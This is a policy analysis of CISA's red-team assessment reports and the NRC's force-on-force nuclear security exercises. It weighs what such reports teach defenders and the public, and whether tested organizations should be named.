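CISA could make the summaries far more informative without naming anyone. To tell whether security is improving, readers would need:

- the number of assessments in each sector, with very small sectors combined so that nobody can recognize their members;
- the number of organizations against which the testers tried each technique, and the number against which it worked;
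- separate results for organizations that CISA had tested before;
- the share of previously reported faults that those organizations had fixed by the retest;
- at least one outcome measured in the same way every year, such as whether the testers gained control of the Windows domain.

Retests would be the most useful because they compare an organization's results with its own earlier results, so changes in which organizations are tested each year wouldn't affect the comparison. Selection bias would remain, since organizations that ask for a second test are probably more diligent than those that don't. CISA should already have much of the necessary material, because every private report lists specific faults that a returning team could check again.

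The 2023 analysis contains one figure that gives some indication of how many networks were vulnerable, because it is a percentage of assessments. In 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments, testers reached a domain administrator's account by cracking scrambled passwords. But CISA doesn't say how many assessments the Coast Guard conducted, so 89% could mean eight out of nine.

### Has the series ended?

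CISA's *Cyber Assessments* page describes the summaries as annual, but in October 2025 it still listed the fiscal 2023 summary, published in September 2024, as the latest. Earlier summaries had appeared within a year of the end of the fiscal year, so one for fiscal 2024 was due by September 2025. No summary for fiscal 2024 or 2025 has been found. CISA may have ended the series, delayed it, or published a later summary with little notice.

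The documented cuts to CISA's testing staff began in early 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* quotes Christopher Chenoweth, a senior penetration tester for CISA under a government contract. He wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, ended the contract, affecting over 100 people, and then cut another red team.

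CISA replied that it had not "laid off" its red team. It said that it had ended contracts to save money, that no CISA employee had lost a job through this action, and that its red teams were working without interruption. Both accounts can be true because contractors aren't CISA employees, but losing 100 contractors would still leave CISA with fewer people to run tests. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CISA also cut probationary employees, including some red-team members.

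The wider agency also lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). In March 2026, during a partial shutdown of its parent department, acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that 60% of the staff were on furlough. Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reports that the agency could do little beyond responding to imminent threats, and an RVA is preventive work. Andersen planned to hire 300 people, according to Greig (2026) in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, but the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about 900 more jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

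On September 1, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA had ended six of its free services because of workload concerns. It isn't clear from that number alone whether the RVA is one of them. The red-team advisory published a week earlier also doesn't show how much testing CISA can still do, because the reported accounts of those tests give no dates.

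In August 2026, five Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to find out which CISA programmes the cuts had affected, writing that little was known about this. The loss of staff is well documented, but no count of testers or of RVAs since fiscal 2023 has been published, so the effect on the number of assessments is not well documented.

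The cuts may also have changed who volunteers. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reports that organizations which used to turn to CISA now look to consultants, industry alliances and other governments. Those that can afford a consultant can leave most easily. If CISA publishes another summary, its sample may therefore include more organizations that had no alternative. If the results were worse, it would be hard to tell whether security had declined or the volunteers had less money.

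## Do other network defenders benefit?

A case report improves security at another organization only if somebody there sees it, recognizes the same weakness in their own network, can afford the repair and carries it out, and the repair works. If four in five of the organizations that reached each step completed it, only about a third would complete all five.

Researchers have measured parts of this chain, but mostly for vulnerability advisories, which announce a flaw in a particular product and explain how to fix it. A red-team report takes more work to apply because it describes how an intruder combined several weaknesses and why nobody stopped the intrusion. Many of those weaknesses are settings or habits that a software update won't fix. Studies of vulnerability advisories are therefore only indirect evidence about red-team reports.

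### Who sees an advisory?

In *No One Drinks From the Firehose*, de Smale, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at 22 Dutch government bodies and critical infrastructure operators in 2020 and went back to 16 of them in 2022. They recruited all 22 from organizations that received notices from the national CERT, the government's computer emergency response team, so the study can't show how many organizations receive no notices.

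The CERT sends about 1,200 notices a year, which cover less than 5% of published flaws. No organization in the study tried to follow the whole stream. Eight organizations, all with fewer than 500 employees, relied on these notices, news websites and sometimes messages from suppliers. No respondent could recall a security incident that resulted from missed information, and the researchers conclude that following so little information can be rational when staff are scarce. The lack of recalled incidents is only limited reassurance, since a team that never heard of a flaw may not realize that an intruder used it.

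Small organizations, then, mostly read what someone they trust has selected for them, and case reports do reach the people who make those selections. Paganini summarized the August 2026 advisory a day after its release, as did Security Magazine in *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026). SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* summarizes Paganini's summary. State offices also pass on CISA's general advisories. Virginia's drinking-water office, for example, does so on the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page.

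The text was easy to find, but none of this shows that anyone at a utility read it. The November 2024 report was 36 pages long, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In three of the Dutch organizations, the person who received security notices was both the security officer and a system administrator. Someone doing both jobs will probably read a half-page summary at most.

### Recognizing the weakness at home

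*From Chaos to Consistency* (Wunder, Aurich and Benenson, 2024) surveyed 197 people who handle security advisories at work. On average they subscribed to 12 mailing lists or similar services, and many often received advisories that didn't affect them. 24% said it was easy to match the systems named in an advisory to their own, while 43% found it complicated. Most rated their security knowledge as advanced or expert, so the average administrator may find it harder. About half of the respondents lived in Germany and only 8% in the United States.

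Part of the trouble is that advisories and customers' records can name the same product differently. One person the researchers interviewed, whose company publishes advisories, said it might write "S7-1511" where the customer's records list only the product family. Other customers have no usable records, and only about 60% of the respondents used an equipment inventory system. The problem is worse for the computers that run pumps and valves. According to *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025), most organizations struggle to keep a complete inventory of them.

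A case report avoids some of these difficulties. Defenders can search shared folders for plain-text passwords without knowing a product number. Other lessons are harder to recognize because the organization believed its defence was working. In the November 2024 case, the protective filter blocked nothing and the alert for new administrator accounts was switched off. An administrator elsewhere could read about both failures and reasonably assume that their own filter and alerts worked. The only way to find out is to imitate the attack and see whether it triggers an alert, which takes time and some skill.

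### From knowing to repairing

The best data on how quickly organizations fix software flaws covers CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, a public list of flaws that have a fix and that attackers have tried to use. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses data from Bitsight, a company that scans for vulnerable machines over the internet. Organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. They met CISA's deadline for only 40% of the catalogue flaws.

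Severity explains part of the difference between 174 and 621 days, because nearly 60% of the catalogue flaws in the sample had a "critical" rating, against 30% of the others. Among critical flaws alone, organizations still fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast, but they fixed listed and unlisted flaws of medium severity at almost the same speed. The rest of the gap could be due either to CISA's catalogue or to the attacks themselves, which lead to news coverage and urgent messages from suppliers.

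Federal civilian agencies had to fix the flaws in CISA's catalogue by set deadlines, while everyone else could treat the catalogue as advice. Edwards found that the agencies fixed 63% more of the flaws on time, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, so the obligation may not explain the whole gap. But *CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026) also suggests that obligations speed up repair. It finds that faster disclosure of critical flaws has not necessarily led to faster repair, and that regulated sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications repaired sooner, presumably because of regulation. CISA's case reports set no deadlines and don't require anyone to act, so they probably prompt less repair than the catalogue does among federal agencies.

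CISA (2026) changed those federal deadlines in June with a new directive that lets agencies defer lower-risk repairs. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that agencies must now fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Agencies have 180 days to adapt, so it is too early to see results.

#### Running out of hands

More recent figures suggest a lack of knowledge isn't the main reason flaws go unrepaired. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations for its yearly report on data breaches. Those organizations fully repaired 26% of the catalogue flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. These medians aren't comparable with Bitsight's 174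 days, because the two companies collected their data differently.

The median organization faced 16 catalogue flaws in 2025, up from 11. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) adds figures from Qualys, a security company that worked with Verizon on the report. The number of individual machines or programs needing a repair for a catalogue flaw rose by 78%, to 527 million. The median time for the items that teams did close stayed at nine days, but they closed a smaller share of the total, and the share of flaws they left entirely untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

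Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so the pressure has probably grown since. A team that already can't keep up gains little from hearing about one more flaw. It could gain more from learning which of its known flaws an intruder would combine to take over the network, and case reports are well suited to showing that. Even then, somebody has to approve the work. In the November 2024 case, staff had told managers about the dangerous software, and the managers decided to accept the risk.

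#### Does the repair keep anyone out?

There is hardly any evidence for the last link. An outside scan can show that a vulnerable machine is no longer visible, but the owner may have moved it instead of repairing it. A scan also can't show whether analysts have authority to disconnect a computer, which was one of the main differences between the two organizations in the 2026 report.

Fixing one way into a network may not help much either. Sistany cites Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that if software contains a great many flaws, removing one leaves attackers with almost as many as before. Networks have the same problem. In 2022 CISA's team found no easy way in through one large organization's internet addresses, so it sent phishing emails. In the November 2024 case phishing failed, and the team got in through a web server. This is a reason to value the lessons about detection more than those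 about entry, since an alarm that somebody reads is useful however the intruder got in.

None of these studies tracks what readers of a red-team report change on their own networks. They make it plausible that some readers fix something, but suggest that most readers who recognize a problem will fix it late or not at all.

### What WaterISAC added for small utilities

WaterISAC condensed the August 2026 advisory into a note of a few short paragraphs for its members. It compared the two organizations and said the water utility did well "not because of a bigger budget" but because its staff knew what normal activity looked like and had permission to act fast. WaterISAC added that, for the small, stretched teams common in the sector, this matters more than the number of tools they own. It also listed the utility's remaining weaknesses in passwords, multifactor authentication and cloud access.

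That list would be just as useful if CISA had called the target "a company". Security Magazine's summary left out both sectors, and its readers still learned to tune their detection tools, break down barriers between teams and review cloud permissions. But they couldn't learn from it that a water utility had caught a professional intruder. Because CISA named the sector, a utility manager who assumes that only banks can do this now has a counterexample, and an administrator asking that manager for the authority to disconnect computers has a precedent.

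WaterISAC's encouragement to small teams goes further than the published facts support, because nothing in its note shows that the utility was small. The utility's staff isolated a computer within two minutes, so somebody was watching the screens. A rural waterworks with one part-time administrator may not have anyone to do that at night. Without knowing the utility's size, members like that can't tell whether the example applies to them.

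### Do defenders need the technique or the name?

Supporters of anonymous publication often say that defenders need to know the technique but not the victim's identity. This is true for common misconfigurations. SC Media's summary of the 2026 tests mentions default credentials and certificate services, the part of a Windows network that issues digital proofs of identity. Almost any organization with a Windows domain can check both without knowing whose network CISA broke into.

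The claim is weaker when the remedy depends on what an organization can afford. In the Dutch study, only organizations with at least 500 employees used vulnerability scanners. Edwards found that larger organizations repaired catalogue flaws faster, which he attributes to better knowledge of their own equipment and clearer plans. A large company can respond to the story of Organization A by merging its monitoring centres, but a small one has none to merge and needs to know what an organization of its own size did.

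Defenders also need to know what equipment was involved. Repairing industrial systems is expensive because an operator has to keep the plant safe and running in the meantime, so operators often use a workaround instead of a patch. In its November 2024 report, CISA described an alarm screen that the team had opened but withheld the organization's sector, so readers who run a pipeline or a power station can't tell how closely that set-up resembles theirs. CISA also withheld the name of the outdated product through which the team got in. Other owners of that product would have had the most urgent reason to act, but they couldn't tell from the report that they were at risk.

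Leaving out names would hurt other defenders most when they share a supplier with the tested company. Suppose a contractor maintains the control systems of ten utilities and uses the same password at each. A public report that "a contractor reused a password" would not help the other nine, because each would assume it meant someone else's contractor. They need the supplier's name, but not the name of the utility that CISA tested.

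In each of these cases, the missing fact is a sector, a size, a product or a supplier. So defenders often need more than the technique, but they rarely need the company's name. Each of these facts, however, also reduces the number of companies the report could be describing. CISA could partly avoid this by publishing the technique and sending the product or supplier only to the organizations concerned, under a marking that forbids them to share it.

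Naming an organization has one practical use for other defenders, who could then call it with questions. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to decide about updates wanted more contact with others in the same position. A utility that wanted to copy Organization B would have questions that no advisory answers, such as who agreed to let analysts cut off a colleague's computer and what happened the first time they did so by mistake. WaterISAC or CISA could relay the questions and answers without revealing who gave the answers.

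### The same faults every year

In February 2023 CISA advised readers to record a baseline of normal activity, tune their tools to detect deviations from it, and enforce phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. In August 2026 its advice again included a baseline and better-tuned tools, and some accounts at the more successful organization still lacked multifactor authentication. A sceptic could fairly conclude that publishing these reports does very little.

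Finding the same faults in successive tests is weak evidence that CISA's reports don't help other defenders, because CISA tested different organizations each time. Nobody knows whether any of them had read the earlier reports, and there is no comparison group of similar organizations that had no chance to read them. Some of the faults may also be older than the advice, since CISA tested the federal agency in the same year that the first report appeared and gives no year for the November 2024 case.

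Five networks are also far too few to reveal a modest effect. Suppose the first report had persuaded 5% of all organizations to fix a certain fault, which would be a very good result for one document. If CISA then tested five organizations at random, there would be a 77% chance that none of them was among that 5%, and the new reports would show no sign of the improvement.

This reply shows that recurring faults don't prove the reports useless, but not that the reports work. A sceptic could argue more strongly that advice to establish a baseline recurs because following it takes months of skilled work, and a fourth report won't supply the staff. Sistany says software companies tend to make the easy repairs first, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately those that require design changes. If the same is true of networks, readers may well have switched on their filters and changed their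 default passwords but left the harder problems alone. CISA's teams would then keep finding those problems even though the reports had done some good.

### What do attackers gain?

Attackers can read the same text. CISA announced the November 2024 report as containing "comprehensive technical details" of its team's activity.

Attackers who exploit newly disclosed software flaws usually do so before defenders repair them. In *BOD 22-01*, the page on its earlier directive, CISA says that attackers have used less than 4% of all known flaws. Of those, they used 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days, well before the median organization in Verizon's data finished its repairs. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* looks at 52 high-profile flaws and finds that organizations repaired 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. Qualys sells tools for faster repair, and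 it chose flaws that attackers had used, so its figure is weak evidence about flaws in general. Attackers had a working method for half of the 52 before anyone disclosed the flaw, so they can't have got it from publication.

Case reports mostly describe older methods that a competent intruder already knows, so the race matters less. The private report that CISA gives the assessed organization would be far more useful to an attacker. Sistany argues that a list of a company's confirmed, unrepaired flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because the attacker doesn't have to search for them. The private report is such a list for an entire network. The public version omits the organization's name and, ideally, any flaws that are still open.

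Attackers can learn from the public version which methods are likely to work. CISA wrote in 2026 that it had never seen an assessed organization use the Microsoft feature that restricts how programs log in to cloud services. Administrators who read this learn that the feature exists and is probably off in their own organization, but attackers learn that this route is open nearly everywhere. An attacker can use the information at once against many targets, while each defender has to change the setting separately. Experienced groups had probably noticed already, so less experienced attackers gain the most.

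The response to this sentence would also be a good first measure of whether case reports work. Microsoft could count how many of its customers had the feature switched on before August 25, 2026, and how many switched it on in the following months, without learning or revealing who Organization A and Organization B are. Some customers would have switched it on anyway, but since CISA had found nobody using it, even a modest jump in the weeks after publication would be hard to explain by chance.

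## What does the public learn when no company is named?

Defenders usually don't need a tested company's name, but the people who depend on the company have different questions. A water utility customer who reads CISA's August 2026 advisory may wonder how well water utilities in general keep intruders out, whether their own utility does, and whether Organization B has fixed its faults.

The advisory hardly helps with any of this. One utility's success doesn't show how many others could match it, and the customer can't tell whether Organization B is the local utility. CISA's case reports mention a few repairs that organizations made during the tests, but readers can't reliably tell from these what the organizations fixed afterwards.

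CISA's yearly summaries cover far more organizations, but they don't describe a sector reliably either, because companies choose whether to request a test and most of the percentages aren't shares of organizations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, publishes yearly totals that avoid both problems.

### Mock attacks on every nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sends mock attackers against the guards of each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, in what it calls a force-on-force inspection. These inspections test guards, fences and alarms rather than computers, but they come close to a compulsory red-team assessment of private companies. The NRC wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, last updated in 2020, that it knew of no other federal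 regulator that ran such exercises at private facilities.

Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NRC tested each plant about once every eight years, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Congress wrote the three-year cycle into the Atomic Energy Act in 2005. The same section requires the NRC to report the results and any corrective action to two congressional committees every year, in both classified and unclassified form.

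A background paper by the NRC staff describes how an inspection works. During a first week at the plant, inspectors tour the site, rehearse attacks in tabletop drills and write the scenarios. The mock attackers then have two weeks to plan and rehearse. In the exercise, they carry blank-firing weapons and laser equipment and try to reach and simulate destroying a "target set". A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or drain the pool that cools spent fuel. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise. The attackers' equipment and tactics must stay within the "design-basis threat", the NRC's definition of the enemy that a plant must be able to repel.

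Until this year, inspectors gave each exercise one of four grades:

- effective, if the guards carried out the approved defence plan and protected the target set;
- marginal, if the attackers simulated destroying part of the target set but not all of it;
- ineffective, if the guards failed to protect the target set;
- indeterminate, if something skewed the exercise so badly that the inspectors couldn't judge it.

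The newest totals are in NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. The reports for 2023 through 2025 cover one full three-year cycle.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspections** | 18 | 19 | 18 | 55 |
| **Exercises** | 35 | 38 | 33 | 106 |
| **Effective** | 33 | 34 | 30 | 97 |
| **Marginal** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
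| **Ineffective** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Indeterminate** | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **Share effective** | 94% | 89% | 91% | 92% |

The 2024 and 2025 totals each include one inspection at a plant that makes nuclear fuel and handles highly enriched uranium. In 2025 the NRC also cancelled three exercises, two because of bad weather and one because government funding had lapsed.

#### What the totals show about the sector

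A plant that expects to fail can't decline the test, so over three years the totals cover both strong and weak plants. The NRC also publishes the number of exercises and gives each one a grade from a fixed set. Readers can therefore see that guards failed outright in 3 of 106 exercises between 2023 and 2025, while CISA's summaries don't let them work out a similar figure for any sector. If all five indeterminate exercises were counted as failures, the total would be 8, or 7.5%.

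The fall from 94% effective in 2023 to 91% in 2025 doesn't show that the guards got worse. The NRC tests about a third of the plants each year, so the two figures mostly cover different plants. Ineffective exercises are also rare. The NRC recorded eight from 2018 to 2025, and never more than two in a year. If the underlying rate had stayed at one a year, chance would still produce between zero and two in about nine years out of ten.

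The 92% figure also isn't the probability that a plant would repel real terrorists. The plant knows the date of the mock attack in advance because it has to arrange for two sets of guards. The attackers can't exceed the design-basis threat, and the public doesn't know exactly what that threat includes. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, runs one of the two teams of mock attackers, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra run the other. The NRC has its inspectors watch for this conflict of interest, and military advisers help supervise the teams, but the arrangement is still a reason for some caution.

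A reader who doesn't know how hard a test was can easily misjudge the pass rate. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compared one failure in 23 nuclear exercises in 2014 with reports that airport screeners had failed 95% of tests with mock explosives and banned weapons. The magazine admitted that the methods differed but still thought the comparison should reassure the public.

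Even when coverage is compulsory, a published total can be uninformative. The NRC's separate cybersecurity inspections of power plants led to 94 findings in 32 inspections in 2023, and 41 in 26 in 2025. Security findings of all kinds fell from 168 to 64 over the same period. Some of this drop may be real improvement, but the NRC partly attributes the latest decline to a change in its own approach to inspections. In June 2025 it also told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed badly, which will usually reduce the number of findings. The force-on-force grades are less vulnerable to this problem because every exercise gets one, whatever the inspectors look at.

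#### What residents can learn about their own plant

The NRC doesn't reveal which plants had ineffective exercises. The details of each finding are Safeguards Information, which the Atomic Energy Act protects from disclosure, and the NRC puts them in a non-public enclosure to its yearly report.

The NRC does publish some security information about each plant by name. Inspectors rate findings by colour, from Green for very low significance through White and Yellow to Red. The NRC's website shows whether a plant's security findings were Green or worse, but since 2004 it hasn't shown which of the worse colours applied. The public summary displays White, Yellow and Red findings all as blue, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* (2023), which covers 2022.

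Publishing only the colour of a finding doesn't help the public judge force-on-force results, though it seems like a sensible compromise between naming and secrecy. Every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 led to a Green finding, so a resident who looks up the local plant would see the same colour whether its guards had lost an entire target set or its staff had made a minor mistake in controlling access.

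The public learns even less about repairs. The NRC states that it promptly reviews significant deficiencies and that plants take temporary measures while they work on lasting fixes, but readers can't tell from this how many faults plants fixed or how long they took. In the 2023 edition, the agency mentions that it inspected one plant again and counted the result among the effective exercises. This tells readers about one repair, but it also means that the year's 33 effective exercises include a second attempt.

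In the edition for 2022, the NRC named the 17 power plants that had gone through full exercises that year and reported that two of the exercises were ineffective. By law, all 17 plants were due for another test by 2025. River Bend in Louisiana, for instance, was on the schedule in both years, although its second inspection was delayed until early 2026. In 2025 the NRC again reported two ineffective exercises. The agency must know whether the same plants failed both times, but the public can't find out. The NRC could have added one sentence saying that no plant failed in both cycles, or that one did, without naming it.

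#### The end of the grades

The NRC may not publish totals like those for 2025 again. NRC staff proposed in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective and to stop treating an ineffective exercise as a violation in itself. They noted that the yearly report to Congress would need a new format because exercises would no longer have formal outcomes. The commissioners approved the change in April in *Staff Requirements* (2026). They also decided that after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC should stop running the attacks and instead observe one exercise that the plant runs itself.

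In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defends the change by arguing that without the labels, both sides will think about what they can learn rather than who won. He adds that plants know their own buildings best, so their involvement will make the scenarios more realistic. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the NRC is phasing out independent inspections that Congress mandated after September 11. The NRC's own staff had listed similar drawbacks. They said people might think that plants were designing their own tests, or that nobody was holding them accountable for correcting deficiencies.

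The change makes the totals much less useful to the public, whatever it does for the guards. Readers could compare cycles because an outside agency ran the attacks and graded them all the same way. A future report might list the weaknesses that plants found and corrected, so readers would at least learn more about repairs. But a plant that searches hard for weaknesses would then look worse than one that barely searches.

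### Why withhold the names?

The case for keeping results anonymous is much the same for nuclear plants as for the companies that CISA tests. It assumes that companies volunteer for tests only if the government protects them from embarrassment, that attackers could use named results to choose targets, and that people are candid about failures only in private.

#### Would companies stop volunteering?

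Some companies would surely withdraw if CISA named them. A board that is free to decline a test has little reason to accept one that might bring bad publicity, even if the test is free. But CISA has never published a test result under a company's name, so nobody knows how many would withdraw. CISA has a waiting list, so it could lose some applicants and still have others to test.

If CISA named the companies it tested, the effect on which companies volunteer might matter more than the effect on how many do. Those that trust their defences would have less to fear from publicity, while those that suspect a problem would stay away, so CISA would spend its time on the organizations that need it least.

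Fear of losing volunteers can't explain why agencies withhold names when no one volunteered. A nuclear plant can't refuse the mock attackers and keep its licence, yet the NRC withholds the names. CISA withheld the name of a federal agency that it attacked without asking, and power-grid regulators have withheld the names of companies they penalized.

Even mandatory tests need the industry's cooperation, though. The plants provide the guards and the people who control the exercise, and the industry provides the attackers. A company that can't refuse a test can still lobby against it. In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to eliminate the exercises that the agency leads, according to the NRC staff, and nine months later the commissioners voted to phase them out. A presidential order telling the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens was also an influence. But power companies pushed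 for the change even though the public never learned which of them had failed, and they would probably have pushed harder if they had been named.

#### Do named results guide attackers?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to tell reporters which two of 24 plants had lost critical targets to mock commandos in one year, saying that someone might then target those plants, according to Energy Digital's *Nuclear Plant War Games Highlight Security Risks*.

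The danger of naming a plant depends on what else is published. Describing the gap in its fence invites an attack, but if only a grade is published, attackers learn only that a gap existed somewhere. The NRC accepts some risk of this kind when it publishes which plants had findings worse than Green.

Even a bare grade is useful to some attackers. A group planning an armed assault gets one attempt, so it would benefit from knowing which plant is weakest. An online criminal gang can probe hundreds of companies with little effort and doesn't need a ranking, although a company that has just publicly failed a test would probably attract more probing. A foreign intelligence service that wants one particular company's secrets has already picked its target, so it would gain little from the grade but a great deal from details of how the company failed.

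The risk also shrinks once the company has fixed the weakness and the testers have checked the fix. The risk is therefore a reason to leave out the method of attack and delay publication, but it doesn't justify hiding the name permanently. Some weaknesses take years to fix, however, and by then few people may care about the finding.

#### Do candid findings need privacy?

The public and the engineers who have to repair a network don't need the same report. The engineers need a frank one, and a company would dispute every line of it if it were going to be published. The NRC already writes two versions, a public one with totals and a private one for Congress with details. In principle, it could add the plant's name and grade to the public version without publishing anything else from the private one.

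The best evidence on this point is the NRC's experience with its grades, which suggests that withholding plants' names doesn't prevent disputes. According to the NRC staff, the words "effective" and "ineffective" encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the scenarios. The industry agreed. The public couldn't see which plant had received which grade, so the plants were evidently worried about their regulator or their pride, and anonymity didn't help with either.

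Withholding names doesn't guarantee an open discussion of failures, but publishing grades would probably make the arguments worse, because a plant facing a public failure would have a strong reason to insist that the exercise was indeterminate. The staff and the industry both wanted a less burdensome programme, though, which is a reason to discount their account somewhat.

The premises make a good case for anonymity when testing is voluntary, but a much weaker one when it is compulsory. Under compulsory testing, there is still a strong argument for keeping the details private and a moderate one for publishing companies' names after a delay.

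### Who can act on a name?

The case for naming is that a company faces no outside consequences for an anonymous failure. Customers don't know to leave, investors don't know to sell, and legislators don't know whose executives to summon. A company that did well, like the water utility in the 2026 report, gets no credit either. If security is expensive and nobody can see it, companies will probably buy too little of it.

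How much a name would help depends on who learns it. Most households can't choose another water utility, and a family near a nuclear plant can't easily avoid its electricity or its risks. They could complain to elected officials, which gives them some influence. Business customers have more power. A hospital choosing between two software suppliers could ask both for their results and reject the worse one, or require repairs in the contract.

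Investors could act as well, but names alone would mislead them if testing were voluntary. Suppose two competitors have equally poor defences. One asks CISA for a test, fails and is named in a report, while the other never asks. Investors and customers would punish the company that had tried to find its faults, which would discourage other companies from asking for tests. If every company had to be tested, investors could compare them fairly, and a good result would count in a company's favour.

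Legislators can act even when the public report names no company. The congressional committees that oversee the NRC receive the non-public version, so their members can question a failing operator without telling the public who it is. Legislators can also write rules and budgets using only the totals. Someone who opposes ending NRC-led exercises doesn't need to know which guards lost to point out that guards have kept losing about one exercise a year despite decades of inspections. But voters can't check whether a committee did anything with the names it received, so they have to trust the committee as well as the regulator.

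Naming companies would therefore be most useful where customers have alternatives and all the competitors have taken the same test, and least useful where the company is a monopoly that volunteered for testing.

### What happened when names became public

The evidence that publicity changes behaviour comes mainly from fields other than security testing. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), by the economist Matthew Johnson, provides some of the strongest. It studies the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations, generally when the fines exceeded about $40,000. Employers just above that cutoff are probably much like those just below it, so Johnson could treat the press release as close to random and compare what happened around the two groups afterwards.

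The large effect was on other employers. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the one named, and these workplaces also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Applying the 73% to security tests would be a mistake. OSHA already listed its inspections by employer on its website, so the employers below the cutoff weren't anonymous. Johnson measured what happens when a regulator publicizes a name, and a named result in a database that nobody reads might do very little. He also didn't compare these press releases with equally prominent ones that left out the name, which might have frightened some of the neighbours too.

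The neighbouring employers had good reason to worry, because OSHA can inspect a workplace without being asked. In a voluntary programme, a company that reads a harsh report about a named competitor can avoid the same treatment simply by never asking for a test. Johnson's result is therefore encouraging for compulsory tests like the NRC's, but among CISA's volunteers the same fear of publicity could reduce testing instead of improving security. A press release about an open network might also help an attacker, whereas one about a missing guard rail doesn't help anyone cause an accident.

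A study of Wisconsin hospitals comes closer to the choice between private and public reporting. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared hospitals whose results were published with hospitals that received their results privately and hospitals that received none. The hospitals with published results made more effort to improve in areas where they had scored badly. The study measured the hospitals' activities rather than patients' health, and the hospitals in the public report came from one part of the state, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

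If companies behave like those hospitals, some of the faults in CISA's private reports go unfixed because no outsider knows about them. The November 2024 case, in which managers accepted a risk despite a private warning, fits this explanation. But naming a company with security faults could attract attackers, a risk that publishing a hospital's poor score doesn't carry.

Data-breach laws are closer in subject. They require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data, and the notice names the company. US states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states with and without them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). Using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%. An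 earlier version, with data only up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

A reduction of 6.1% is modest, and companies may not be responsible for all of it. People who receive a breach notice can watch their bank accounts or freeze their credit, which prevents some thefts even if the company doesn't improve its security. A red-team assessment has no victims to warn, so publishing its results wouldn't bring that benefit. Naming the company could also alert thieves to a weakness they haven't yet found, whereas the thieves behind a breach already know about the intrusion.

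## How can an unnamed organization be identified?

An agency that withholds a company's name must also keep readers from working it out. In three American cases from 2019 and 2020, readers identified the unnamed organization by comparing published facts, asking the government for its records, or finding people who knew. None of these cases involved a red-team assessment, but the same methods would work on a case report about one.

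### Details that outsiders can check

CISA's alert *Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations* (2020) describes an attack on a natural gas compression facility, which keeps gas moving along a pipeline. CISA withheld the operator's name, the location and the date, but described the attack in detail. A phishing link let the intruder into the office network and from there into the operational technology network. The ransomware disabled Windows machines on both networks, so the operators lost some of their readings but never lost control of the plant. They took four hours to shut the facility down. Other compression facilities then had to stop as well, and the whole pipeline was down for about two days.

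Most of these details could describe many operators. The two-day shutdown is more revealing because outsiders would have noticed it. Companies that ship gas through a pipeline know when it shuts down, and interstate pipelines normally post notices of outages for their customers. A customer who remembered the shutdown could have guessed the operator from CISA's alert alone, and anyone else who knew roughly when it happened could have searched the notices.

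CISA's red-team case reports carry less of this risk because tests rarely interrupt service. Their riskiest detail may be the three million internet addresses in the 2023 report, since public registries list who holds large blocks of addresses.

### Two descriptions of one event

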